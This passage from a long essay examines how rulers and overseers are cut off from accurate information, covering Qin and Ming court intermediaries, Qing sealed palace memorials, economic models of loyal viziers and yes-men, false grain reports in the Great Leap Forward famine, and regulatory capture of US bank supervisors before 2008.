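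In the other chapter, all the attendants say the deer is a horse. The emperor concludes that he is losing his mind, sends for a diviner and withdraws to a park to purify himself. In this version, the lie misleads the emperor as well as silencing the court. He sees the deer for himself but trusts his attendants' unanimous answer over his own eyes, not realising that they all have the same reason to give it.

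The two versions can't both be accurate, and perhaps neither is. Sima Qian lived under the Han dynasty, which had replaced the Qin and whose rulers welcomed accounts of Qin misrule. Stories about the Qin court also varied early on. Sima Qian wrote that Zhao Gao and Li Si forged the order that put the Second Emperor on the throne, but in a Han-period bamboo manuscript now at Peking University, the First Emperor openly chooses this son as his heir. Zhao Gao's dominance of the court in its last years is much more certain than the story that he brought a deer into it.

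### The eunuch who held the red brush

Wei Zhongxian's power over the Ming emperor Tianqi (r. 1620–1627) is better documented, and it rested on office procedure. Under the Ming, senior officials known as grand secretaries read reports to the throne, called memorials, and drafted a reply to each on a slip of paper. The emperor approved or changed the draft in red ink. In practice he wrote out only a few replies, and eunuchs in the palace's Directorate of Ceremonial copied the rest in red. Wei could not read, but with the support of the emperor's former wet nurse he won a senior post in the directorate, where literate colleagues handled the documents for him.

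The official history of the Ming, completed in 1739, describes how Wei's circle used this position. Tianqi loved carpentry, and the eunuchs brought him state business when he was busy measuring and planing. He would tell them impatiently that he knew all about it and they should handle it.

In 1624 an official named Yang Lian submitted a memorial accusing Wei of twenty-four crimes. The emperor had Wang Tiqian, a eunuch allied with Wei, read it aloud, and Wang left out the most important passages. The emperor reprimanded Yang, who died in prison the following year.

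The carpentry story deserves some suspicion. Much of what historians know about life inside Tianqi's palace comes from Liu Ruoyu, a eunuch from Wei's circle who wrote in prison to clear his own name. The scholars who compiled the official history belonged to a class that despised eunuchs, and they worked for the dynasty that had replaced the Ming. The evidence is much firmer for the document procedure, the persecution of Yang and his allies, and the end of Wei's career. Tianqi died in 1627, and within months his successor had dismissed Wei, who hanged himself.

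### A sealed channel to the emperor

The Manchu rulers of the Qing dynasty, who took Beijing in 1644, inherited the Ming system of paperwork, which Elliott (2001) describes in *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty*. Routine memorials carried a summary and had to quote all the earlier correspondence on the matter in full, so they were often three to five centimetres thick. A provincial memorial went first to a Transmission Office outside the palace, then to translators, and then to the Grand Secretariat, whose staff attached a slip with a recommended reply. More than 16,000 of these slips survive in one collection, some with the emperor's corrections. But a busy emperor could settle a case from the summary and the slip, without opening the memorial.

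Palace memorials bypassed all these intermediaries. The official had to write the report without help. He locked it in a wooden box or sealed it in an envelope with wax, and a private courier, usually one of his bondservants, carried it to an office at the edge of the inner palace. The emperor read it, wrote comments on it in red and sent it back. From 1722, officials had to return these annotated originals to the palace at the end of each year.

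The system seems to have started as improvised secret letters. In 1679 the Kangxi emperor (r. 1661–1722) sent a messenger to a general in Manchuria with orders to investigate quietly whether the region had gold, silver and other metals worth mining. The general replied in secret, and the two later corresponded about army personnel and a planned imperial visit. At first only a few Manchu officials could use the channel, and they wrote in Manchu. When Kangxi extended it to two trusted bondservants in 1693, he told them that nobody must know about their memorials. Ordinary Chinese officials gained access about ten years later.

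The new system gave emperors privacy and let them make decisions without setting precedents that would bind them later. They did not adopt it for speed, since routine memorials tended to reach the capital faster until at least 1728.

Officials could still flatter the emperor in private memorials. In 1689, while Kangxi was touring the south, the grand secretary Isangga wrote to him from Beijing that the people of Shandong were elated by a tax exemption and thought their lord had surpassed the sage kings of antiquity. Kangxi wrote "Acknowledged" on it, as he did on eight of Isangga's eleven surviving memorials. Elliott suggests that this sort of reassurance may have led Kangxi to ask other officials for private reports. The sealed box kept clerks from altering Isangga's words, but his career still depended on pleasing Kangxi.

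### What the Yongzheng emperor learned

Kangxi's son, the Yongzheng emperor (r. 1722–1735), used the channel much more. About 10,000 palace memorials survive from Kangxi's sixty-one years and about 33,000 from Yongzheng's thirteen, or roughly seven a day. Part of the difference comes from the rule that officials return the originals, which made later memorials more likely to survive. But more people were also writing them. The main Beijing catalogues of Manchu-language palace memorials list 91 authors for Kangxi's reign and 271 for Yongzheng's.

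Several officials wrote separately from the same province, so the emperor could check one man's account of a harvest, or of a colleague, against another's. None could be sure what the others had written, so an official who hid bad news risked being exposed by a colleague. Han Fei had wanted to keep officials from conferring, and the sealed boxes came close to doing so. Each official could also add to what the others had told the emperor, which is roughly the condition under which competing senders reveal more than colluding ones would.

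A Columbia University guide to Qing government, prepared with the historian Madeleine Zelin, credits the palace memorials with giving the emperors of this era more accurate reports on local conditions than earlier dynasties had. That is a historian's judgement, and nobody can measure how accurate the reports were. The guide separately describes Yongzheng's greatest reform, which gave local governments a regular revenue of their own. They had previously relied heavily on irregular charges that invited corruption. The palace memorials probably helped with this reform, because a governor could discuss in a sealed letter what his subordinates were really collecting without admitting it in the official record.

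One of the channel's failures is easier to trace. In 1730 floods struck Henan, where the governor-general was Tian Wenjing, one of the officials Yongzheng trusted most. The emperor assumed that Tian would manage and sent nobody else to organise relief. Only the next year did he hear that people in the flooded counties were selling their children. In the edict that followed, he excused Tian as an old, sick man whose subordinates had deceived him. The emperor had not sought a second opinion on Tian, and by this account Tian had much the same problem with his own subordinates.

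### The council and the copies

The Grand Council grew out of small groups of advisers whom Yongzheng gathered around him in the 1720s, mainly to run military campaigns quickly and in secret. By the 1730s it was the most powerful body in the government. Elliott notes that from 1730 its clerks kept systematic copies of almost everything that passed through it, and that the Council eventually took over transmitting the palace memorials. The memorials became much less private under the Qianlong emperor (r. 1735–1796). As their number grew, councillors and clerks began to read them, summarise them and draft the emperor's replies, as the Grand Secretariat had long done for routine memorials.

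This change could happen without anyone intending harm. The emperor could read only so many memorials by himself, and the channel's success brought in more than he could read. By the nineteenth century palace memorials had almost entirely replaced routine ones, which the government abolished in 1901. The routine memorial had itself begun as a Ming attempt to give officials a more effective way to reach the emperor.

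Heshen, a young guardsman who became Qianlong's favourite, joined the council in 1776 and came to dominate it. Towards the end of the reign, officials were sending the council a duplicate of whatever they sent to the emperor. Even if the original arrived sealed, Heshen could learn its contents from the duplicate, and every official who wrote to the emperor knew this.

Qianlong formally abdicated in 1796 but kept control until he died in February 1799, aged eighty-seven. Within days his son, the Jiaqing emperor, arrested Heshen, ordered officials to report directly to the throne and banned the duplicates. He then forced Heshen to kill himself. One of the twenty charges was that Heshen had delayed and concealed reports from the armies fighting a major rebellion. Jiaqing wanted to justify destroying his father's favourite, so the charges should be treated with some caution. The ban is better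 evidence, since Jiaqing would have had little reason to forbid a practice that didn't exist. It is harder to say how far Heshen misled Qianlong and how far Qianlong, by then very old, had simply stopped checking.

### Why rulers choose loyal viziers

*Dictators and Their Viziers*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, offers a general explanation for why a ruler would keep an illiterate eunuch at the centre of government when he had thousands of examination graduates to choose from. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a competent vizier, or chief minister, is good at judging how dangerous the ruler's enemies are. The ruler needs that skill, but the vizier can also use it to judge when treason is likely to succeed.

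To take some invented numbers, suppose a ruler pays his vizier 1 for staying loyal, and a plotter invites the vizier to join a coup. One plotter in four is strong enough to win with the vizier's help and would reward him with 3. The rest would fail, and the vizier would get nothing. A vizier who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones expects only 0.75 from treason, so he stays loyal. If he can always tell, he will betray the ruler whenever a strong plotter comes along.

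Between these extremes, the vizier gains from treason once he puts the chance of success above one in three. By Bayes's rule, a plotter who looks strong to him will exceed that chance if he judges plotters correctly more than 60 percent of the time. At this wage, the ruler can't safely employ anyone with better judgement than that. Doubling the wage raises the limit to about 86 percent. If 30 percent of plotters are strong instead of 25, the limit at the original wage falls to about 54 percent. A poor or insecure ruler therefore has to employ a worse adviser, though he may have more need of a good one.

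One of the model's authors called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful as a rough guide but not for precise forecasts. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* gives another reason to fear able subordinates. It argues that dictators worry about competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime. These armies may never attempt a coup, but they have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising unless the rebels threaten the whole elite.

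The Chinese cases partly fit the model. Yongzheng's general Nian Gengyao won fame on the western frontier, and the emperor then had him put to death. Eunuchs looked safe because they could not found a dynasty. But loyalty in the model means only that the vizier doesn't join a plot. Wei Zhongxian and Heshen seem to have been loyal in that sense, and neither needed to threaten the throne to control what reached the emperor. Each fell soon after the emperor who had favoured him died.

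Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, find it surprising that dictators, who need information to survive, almost always end up cut off from it and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. Fear makes this worse because frightened people say less (the dictator's dilemma) and because it affects whom the ruler appoints. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin show that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes of losing power, so the ruler puts even more weight on loyalty when choosing subordinates. The better-informed people who remain have no chance of stopping a disastrous decision.

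## Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward: what a feared ruler is told

In 1958 and 1959 officials all over China, each looking after his own career, sent up harvest figures that matched Mao Zedong's hopes and bore little relation to the actual harvests. Heshen had controlled what Qianlong heard from the provinces, but no single minister did so under Mao. The state took grain from the villages based on the false figures. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) cites estimates that the famine of 1959–61 killed between 16 and 30 million people. Dikötter's *Mao's Great Famine* uses party archives to argue for at least 45 million deaths between 1958 and 1962, some of them from violence.

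Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China fast enough to overtake Britain within fifteen years. The party merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of farm workers into industry. Mao made senior planners who had urged caution confess their mistakes, and the party removed doubters in the provinces and promoted enthusiasts.

Targets rose at every level. According to Dikötter, the central government set one target it required and a higher one it expected. Each province had to treat the higher figure as its own minimum and add a still higher one, and the counties did the same. At meetings, units judged advanced received red flags and those judged backward received white ones. Mao also pressured leaders in person. When Zhou Xiaozhou, the party leader in Hunan, explained that the climate allowed only one rice crop a year, Mao told him to leave, then opened a book.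 Zhou promised two crops, and later, under threat of being denounced as backward, began to inflate his figures.

Officials called a record harvest a "sputnik", after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September Qinghai had claimed 64 tonnes for wheat and Guangdong about 450 tonnes for rice. The real average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that reported their 1958 output to Beijing, and all of them exaggerated. Shandong overstated its harvest by 308 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent and Jilin, which exaggerated least, by 13 percent.

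### How the false figures moved grain

In December 1958 the leadership put the year's harvest at 375 million tonnes, almost double the previous year's. Bernstein (1984), in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants*, traces the later corrections of that figure to 250 million in 1959 and 200 million in 1961. The 1959 harvest was worse, at 170 million tonnes, but leaders believed it was 270 million.

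Inflated harvest figures made heavy procurement look light. One county in Henan planned to sell the state twice as much grain in 1958 as in 1957, while supposedly harvesting ten times as much. On paper, the state's share fell from 15 percent to 3 percent. If the harvest had stayed at its 1957 level, the share would have doubled to 30 percent. Nationally, the state took 45 percent of the 1959 crop, up from 31 percent the year before, though it sold some of this back to the villages.

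Beijing also acted as if it had grain to spare. Mao proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell by about 10 percent in 1959. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes that year, the highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s, and were still about 2.7 million in 1960. In *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attribute 61 percent of the collapse in output to government policy. Industry drew resources away from farming, and procurement left peasants too poorly fed to work well, which reduced the next harvest.

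Mao came close to changing course. In early 1959 he criticised the communes for taking too much from peasants, and at a party conference at Lushan that July he suggested restoring limits on procurement. Then the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a long letter that criticised the Leap and the false reports but did not mention famine. Mao purged Peng and began a new campaign against "rightists". Officials who had seen this went on reporting good harvests.

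### What Beijing knew

Nobody can directly observe what the leaders knew in 1959, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to hungry villages. If Beijing knew which provinces were short, it should have taken less from them, and provincial officials who knew of the shortages should have sold more back.

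The study covers the provinces from 1954 to 1966 and controls for population, urbanisation, total procurement and rainfall. The table shows its estimates for each 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Grain Beijing took out of the province | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 tonnes less | 22 tonnes more |
| 1956 | 29 tonnes less | 26 tonnes more |
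| 1959 | 4 tonnes more (not distinguishable from zero) | 15 tonnes more |
| 1960 | 4 tonnes less (not distinguishable from zero) | 11 tonnes more |
| 1961 | 12 tonnes less | 5 tonnes more |

Beijing responded to the floods of 1954 and 1956 but not to the much larger shortages of 1959 and 1960, while provincial officials responded throughout. Measuring the famine by death rates or by the number of surviving children born each year gives broadly similar results for the famine years. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine at least a year before Beijing did.

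That conclusion assumes Beijing would have helped if it had known. The argument is that Mao could not safely ignore mass death among the peasants, who were the party's base, and that he did reverse course in 1961. But Dikötter reports that in March 1958 Mao mused aloud that one province's irrigation plans might kill 30,000 people and another's 20,000. Bernstein's later article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), shows that in late 1958 Mao condemned practices that had led to starvation and deaths, and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. He still revived the Leap after Lushan. When a few officials reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they wrote back that the problem was under control.

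Part of the pattern may also be due to a 1958 reform, which gave provinces control over their own grain and fixed the amounts they sent out at roughly 1957 levels. Transfers might therefore have stopped responding to harvests even if Beijing had been better informed. The exports and the cut in planting are perhaps stronger evidence of ignorance, since a government that knew it was short of grain had little reason to plant less of it. The evidence as a whole suggests that Mao knew some people were starving but badly underestimated how many, and that he had made it dangerous for officials to tell him.

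### Could honest reports have prevented the famine?

Meng, Qian and Yared (2010), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, emphasize the role of a procurement system that couldn't respond to new information. They estimate that China produced about three times as much food in 1959 as it needed to prevent deaths. They also find that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates, the reverse of the usual relationship.

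Their example has two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food. In a normal year region A grows 225 tonnes and region B grows 150. One year in five, both harvests are 20 percent smaller. The government wants everyone to eat equally well, but has to decide in advance how much to take from each region. It expects an average harvest of 216 tonnes in A and 144 in B, so it takes 96 from A and 24 from B, planning to leave 120 for each region and 120 for the city. In a bad year A grows 180 tonnes and keeps 84, while B grows 120 and keeps 96. Both regions go hungry, and the more productive one suffers more, although no official has lied and the government favours nobody.

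Meng and colleagues accept that false reports could have made the famine worse. Fan and colleagues accept that procurement was rigid, but point out that it had adjusted to the floods and did so again in 1961. They think it failed to adjust in between because Beijing didn't know the size of the harvest. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what would have helped. In the example, honest reports don't help if they arrive after the government has fixed its quotas. If the reports are false, a more flexible system may do more harm. Before 1958, China based quotas on normal past yields and held them for three years. The Leap based them instead on the harvest expected that year, so an official who exaggerated the harvest could directly raise what his villages owed.

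Pressure from above had its own measurable effect on death rates. Beijing set most counties' yield targets by location, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a geographic boundary could have very different targets but similar soil and weather. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared deaths across these boundaries, where a sudden difference probably came from the target. They found that raising the target by one standard deviation increased the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand. Official figures put the national death rate at 10.8 per thousand in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. Liu and Zhou also found that high targets led to excessive procurement. This could have happened because officials inflated their reports to match the targets, or because they seized more of a harvest whose size they knew.

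### Agreeing with the boss without fear

Fear was plainly a factor in 1959, but officials may shade their reports without it. Suppose, as in Prendergast's model of yes-men, that an official surveys a district's harvest and earns more the closer his report is to the boss's opinion. In this invented example, the survey has an average squared error of 100, so it is typically off by about 10 tonnes, and the boss's opinion has an average squared error of 300. The official also has a hint of the boss's opinion, which differs from the actual opinion by an average squared error of 100. The errors are independent and average zero, and nobody has any other information.

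The official needs to predict the boss's opinion. His survey predicts it with a squared error of 400 (100 + 300), and the hint with one of 100. The best prediction weights each inversely to its error, so the hint counts four times as much:

report = 0.2 × survey + 0.8 × hint.

If the survey found 100 tonnes and the hint suggests 120, he reports 116, even though nobody has threatened him. Reporting 116 reduces the expected squared gap between his report and the boss's opinion from 400 to 80.

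The boss could have reduced their squared error from 300 to 75 by combining an honest survey with their own opinion. With the shaded report, the best they can do is 255, even if they know exactly how the official arrived at it. A boss who takes the report at face value does no worse in this example, but thinks the error is only 75, because they treat the report as independent of their own opinion, which it partly repeats. If the boss announces their opinion first, as Mao did, the official will repeat it and has no reason to survey the harvest.

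Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied to Prendergast that a better-designed contract can secure both effort and honest reports. If they are right, the boss could fix the problem by changing how he or she pays for advice.

The model leaves out competition between officials and the effect of their reports on Mao's expectations, both of which were important in the Leap. In the model, an official moves his report towards the boss's opinion but never past it, whereas the sputniks kept going up. Nyman and Cummins show in *Yes Men in Tournaments* that competition between employees can itself make them agree too much with preconceived ideas. In 1958 an official who wanted a red flag also had to beat his neighbours, and each new record gave Mao reason to expect more.

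The boss in Prendergast's model also understands the distortion and isn't misled on average. Mao and his colleagues knew that officials exaggerated, and they tried to correct for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, who was in charge of agriculture, marked down the local figures and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, with 375 million guaranteed even in the worst case. The actual harvest was 200 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues suggest that wishful thinking kept the leaders from discounting the reports enough.

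### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the best-known account of how fear keeps a ruler ignorant. The more threatened people feel, the less willing they are to say or do anything that might displease the ruler, so the ruler knows less about what they really think and has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe concluded that the more power a dictator has, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

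In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) accept the premise that repression hides discontent but not the conclusion, because repression also makes discontent easier to crush. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. The ruler can mobilise the security forces, which is costly but always works. If he doesn't, he survives a challenge from the opposition only if he is popular.

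Suppose a ruler is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression. The opposition will stay at home if it puts the chance that he is unpopular at 30 percent or less. In a mild regime where q is 0.25, a cheered ruler is popular 80 percent of the time (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25)). That leaves a 20 percent chance that he is unpopular, so the opposition stays at home and he doesn't need to mobilise. If people jeer, he knows he must mobilise. He faces no dilemma in either case.

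The dilemma arises when people cheer but the cheers aren't convincing. If q is 0.6, a cheered ruler is popular only 62.5 percent of the time, and the opposition will challenge him. He can mobilise against a threat that may not exist, or do nothing and lose power if the cheers were false. If the burden of mobilising is half of what power is worth to him, he should take the risk of doing nothing. In a much more repressive regime he should mobilise, because the cheers mean even less and using his forces is less of a burden. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania, who took such a risk and lost. In December 1989 he stepped onto a balcony expecting support from a crowd his party had assembled, but the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

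A partly rigged election can ease the dilemma. In the example, the ruler should arrange to win every time if he is popular and about 71 percent of the time if he isn't. A victory then leaves a 30 percent chance that he is unpopular, just low enough to deter the opposition, and his chance of survival without mobilising rises from 62.5 to 89 percent. The election works like the prosecutor's investigation, with the opposition as the judge. It may not help his subjects, since the published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), notes that manipulating information in this way can allow for more repression.

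Mao's case fits the premise of Gehlbach and colleagues' model better than it fits the rest of the model. He lacked information about harvests, which an election would not have supplied, and the people in the villages who might have opposed him knew far more about the famine than he did. The ruler in the model also knows how likely the cheers are to be false, whereas Mao seems to have underestimated that likelihood.

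### Why touring the country did not help

On 4 August 1958 Mao went to see the fields of Xushui, a showcase county. He asked officials what they would do with all their surplus grain and suggested that people could eat five meals a day. But local officials had prepared what he and other leaders saw. Mao's doctor heard that farmers had transplanted rice along Mao's route to suggest a bumper harvest. In Macheng, another model county, officials warned villagers not to criticise the Leap in front of visitors, and the provincial leader found farmers eating mounds of rice laid out for his inspection. Xushui's leader locked up some 7,000 people between 1958 and 1960, so visitors were unlikely to meet anyone who would complain.

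The officials who had written the reports also arranged the tour, so it was not an independent check on their figures. Mao, who had grown up in a peasant family, probably trusted what he saw in a field more than written figures.

Mao had few other sources against which to check the grain reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal the shortage, and newspapers were celebrating "sputniks", as claimed record harvests were called. Local leaders controlled the statistical offices. The national director of statistics, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them later. The state did hold some evidence of the deaths, since Dikötter draws on police reports from the time, but it had no channel like the sealed memorials sent to Qing emperors to carry that evidence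 past the officials it incriminated.

Mao could also explain away bad news. Bernstein describes how Mao told colleagues in early 1959 that production teams almost everywhere were hiding grain in secret cellars guarded by sentries. Many teams were hiding grain, and Mao defended them at the time. But once leaders believed that villages had hidden stocks, they could no longer take an empty granary as proof that a village was hungry. In a short story that Bernstein uses as evidence, set after Lushan, a village that has exaggerated its harvest must hand over an extra 100,000 catties (about 50 tonnes) to officials searching for concealed grain.

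In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of it only in late October 1960. He then sent colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the party, spent two months in his home district in Hunan in early 1961. The bodyguards and Liu had local ties, and Liu stayed far too long for officials to keep up a staged welcome. The disaster was also much harder to hide by then, so the visits were not the only reason it was exposed. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, and Fan and colleagues estimate that annual excess deaths fell from about 10 million to 2 million.

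## Bank supervisors before the 2008 crisis: regulators who came to think like banks

Mao had to send his bodyguards home to find out what was happening in their villages. American bank supervisors had much better access to the banks they oversaw. They could examine a bank's books, and their agencies typically stationed staff inside the largest banks. They still let the banks take risks that led to the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

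*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes two decades in which federal agencies mostly gave the financial industry what it wanted. The four main banking agencies let banks hold less capital (the cushion that absorbs losses) against complex securities built from loans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the big investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, and barely used the oversight powers it received in return. The Federal Reserve chose not to enforce consumer protection laws against nonbank mortgage lenders owned by bank holding companies.

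A bank supervisor is both an agent of the legislature and a check on the banks. The three main theories of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, differ over whether the regulator knows it is happening.

### Buying a regulator

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His argument, which Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, starts from the fact that small groups have more at stake per member. Suppose a rule costs 10 million households $10 a year each and earns five banks $20 million each. Hardly anyone will campaign over $10, but each bank can pay for lobbyists and political donations and encourage its employees to vote for helpful politicians. Stigler's theory predicts that concentrated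 industries will usually beat scattered consumers. Later economists acknowledged that consumers sometimes organise well enough to win.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions, fits this theory best. It collected fees from the institutions it supervised, much as factories in Gujarat paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Kwak calls it perhaps the worst offender, because it seems to have attracted institutions with the promise of lax regulation. A sincere belief in free markets would hardly explain why it allowed one of them, IndyMac, to backdate a capital injection, which made IndyMac look healthier and helped it avoid further restrictions.

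### Hiding what the regulator knows

Laffont and Tirole's model has three tiers: a firm, the agency that regulates it, and Congress. Congress doesn't know whether the firm is efficient. It covers the firm's costs and also pays its managers for the effort of reducing them. If Congress has to pay enough to satisfy an inefficient firm, an efficient one can reach the same costs with less effort and keep the difference, which economists call a rent.

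Sometimes the agency finds proof that the firm is efficient. It can show Congress the proof or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't forge evidence. Let Φ be the rent an efficient firm keeps if Congress stays ignorant, and r the extra reward the agency earns by disclosing the proof. Giving the agency a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ), because bribes carry legal risks and favours are worth less than cash. Hiding the proof then pays if

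Φ > (1 + λ)r.

Suppose that cutting costs by e takes effort worth e²/2, with all figures in millions of dollars, and that an efficient firm's costs start out 2 lower. If Congress wants an inefficient firm to cut its costs by 6, it must pay 18. An efficient firm can reach the same costs by cutting only 4, which takes effort worth 8, so its rent is 10. If λ is 1, Congress must offer the agency a reward of at least 5 to make hiding the proof unprofitable. Congress can also ask an inefficient firm to cut only 4, which lowers the rent to 6 and the necessary reward to 3.

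In the model, Congress does best by always preventing the deal. An observer would then see no bribes, only rewards for agencies that disclose and weaker incentives for firms to cut costs. So a lack of visible corruption is poor evidence that capture doesn't matter. The model also predicts that groups have power when they gain from keeping Congress ignorant. Customers who want more output at a lower price want Congress to be informed, so they have no reason to pay for the agency's silence.

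A firm may be able to capture a regulator without a bribe. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, model a government that pays a regulator for information but can't judge its quality. The firm offers the regulator a free but less accurate study. The regulator passes it on to save the cost of doing the work, and the firm keeps a larger rent because the government knows less. In one of their examples, the US workplace safety agency relied on an estimate from industry consultants that complying with a vinyl chloride rule would cost $1 billion, but firms spent about $228–278 million. The SEC's reliance on investment banks' own models looks rather similar.

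### Thinking like a banker

In Kwak's theory of cultural capture, regulators come to share the industry's view of the public interest because of whom they identify with, whom they admire and whom they know. This can happen without bribes and without regulators knowingly neglecting their jobs.

In 2010, people setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." People trust members of their own group more, even when chance decided who belongs to it. Kwak cites a study of a Swiss officer training programme in which participants randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Before 2010 no federal agency had the main task of protecting consumers from banks, so few people became bank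 regulators to do that. Many regulators also went on to work for the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

People are more likely to adopt ideas from those with high status, even on subjects those people know little about. Kwak mentions a society in which people listen more to the best turtle hunters on other matters too. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and the theories they favoured had the support of Nobel laureates. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between a theory that famous economists supported and old rules that everyone knew were crude, such as one that treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan.

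Personal relationships also make it harder for regulators to be strict with banks. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they responded to the pace of colleagues who could watch them from behind, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues. Banks can keep up regular contact with regulators more easily than consumer groups can. In 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives said that probably more than 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

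These findings make cultural capture plausible, but they come from cashiers and trainee officers, so they can't show how strongly it affected bank supervisors. The most direct evidence comes from inside the New York Fed, which supervised many of Wall Street's largest firms. In 2009 it asked David Beim of Columbia University to investigate its supervision of banks. His internal report, which the news organisation ProPublica later made public, described a culture of deference. According to the extract in ProMarket, a number of people believed that "supervisors paid excessive deference to banks" and were therefore less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. ProMarket adds that none of the supervisors seemed to act out of material self-interest.

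The Beim report records what people thought in 2009, when they already knew how badly things had gone. The deference it describes also fits more than one theory. A supervisor who doesn't look for problems may be relying on the bank's own information, as in soft capture. One who finds a problem and lets it drop is closer to the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, which hides what it knows. Sympathy with the bankers could lead a supervisor to do either.

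### Capture, error or ideology?

The regulators may simply have been wrong. Kwak accepts that a reasonable policy can turn out badly, and that many of these policies had a plausible defence. In the 1990s, for example, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Citibank's main regulator, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under the rule, Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won. The timing looks like a favour, but one can also argue that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper.

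If the agencies had been making honest mistakes, some of their decisions should have hurt the banks. The decisions generally went the way the industry wanted, which counts against random error, but ordinary ideology would produce the same pattern. From Ronald Reagan onwards, presidents who favoured deregulation appointed officials who already agreed with them. Conservative think tanks and much of academic finance supported the same ideas.

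Separating ideology from cultural capture would require comparing supervisors who began with similar beliefs but had different amounts of contact with the banks. An agency that rotated examiners between banks at random could make this comparison. If cultural capture were at work, examiners should become more lenient the longer they stayed at one bank. That result would still be ambiguous, because they would also be learning more about the bank and perhaps hoping for a job there.

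Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, since people always have several reasons for their beliefs. This makes the theory hard to falsify. For example, in 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and policy didn't change. If regulators adopt the views of high-status people, Rajan's status should have made the Fed more likely to listen. A defender of the theory could reply that loyalty to the group outweighed his status, but if the Fed had listened, the defender could have cited his status as the reason.

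Kwak replies that if agencies ignore an influence because it is hard to test, they will guard only against bribery and closely related forms of influence. This is a good reason to take precautions, but it isn't evidence that cultural capture caused the failures before 2008.

Other writers have been too quick to diagnose capture of any kind. Moss and Carpenter (2014), in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the volume containing Kwak's chapter, point out that every regulatory decision benefits somebody. In their example, every major interest group, including listeners, supported the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal to expand the broadcast spectrum in 1927. Many writers attributed the refusal to established broadcasters, but the historical record contains essentially no evidence that they influenced it. Another chapter in the volume argues that in very complex industries,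 honest regulators may still have to favour firms because they depend on those firms for information.

### When a persuadable regulator is useful

Reiss (2014) objects to calling close relationships with industry "capture", because the word condemns them from the start and hides their benefits. Industry often has information that nobody else has, and is more willing to share it with a friendly regulator.

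*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) includes this trade-off in a model of how industry shapes a regulator's preferences. In the model, industry can spend money in two ways to align the regulator's preferences with its own. One only changes those preferences, while the other also produces information that reduces uncertainty about a policy's effects. The prospect of winning over the regulator gives industry a reason to produce more of this information.

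An invented example shows why a legislature might want a regulator whom industry can influence. On a policy scale, the legislature's ideal is 0 and the industry's is 10. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the result and its ideal. Results miss the regulator's target by a random error, and the square of that error averages 9. An industry study costing 20 would reduce that average to 1.

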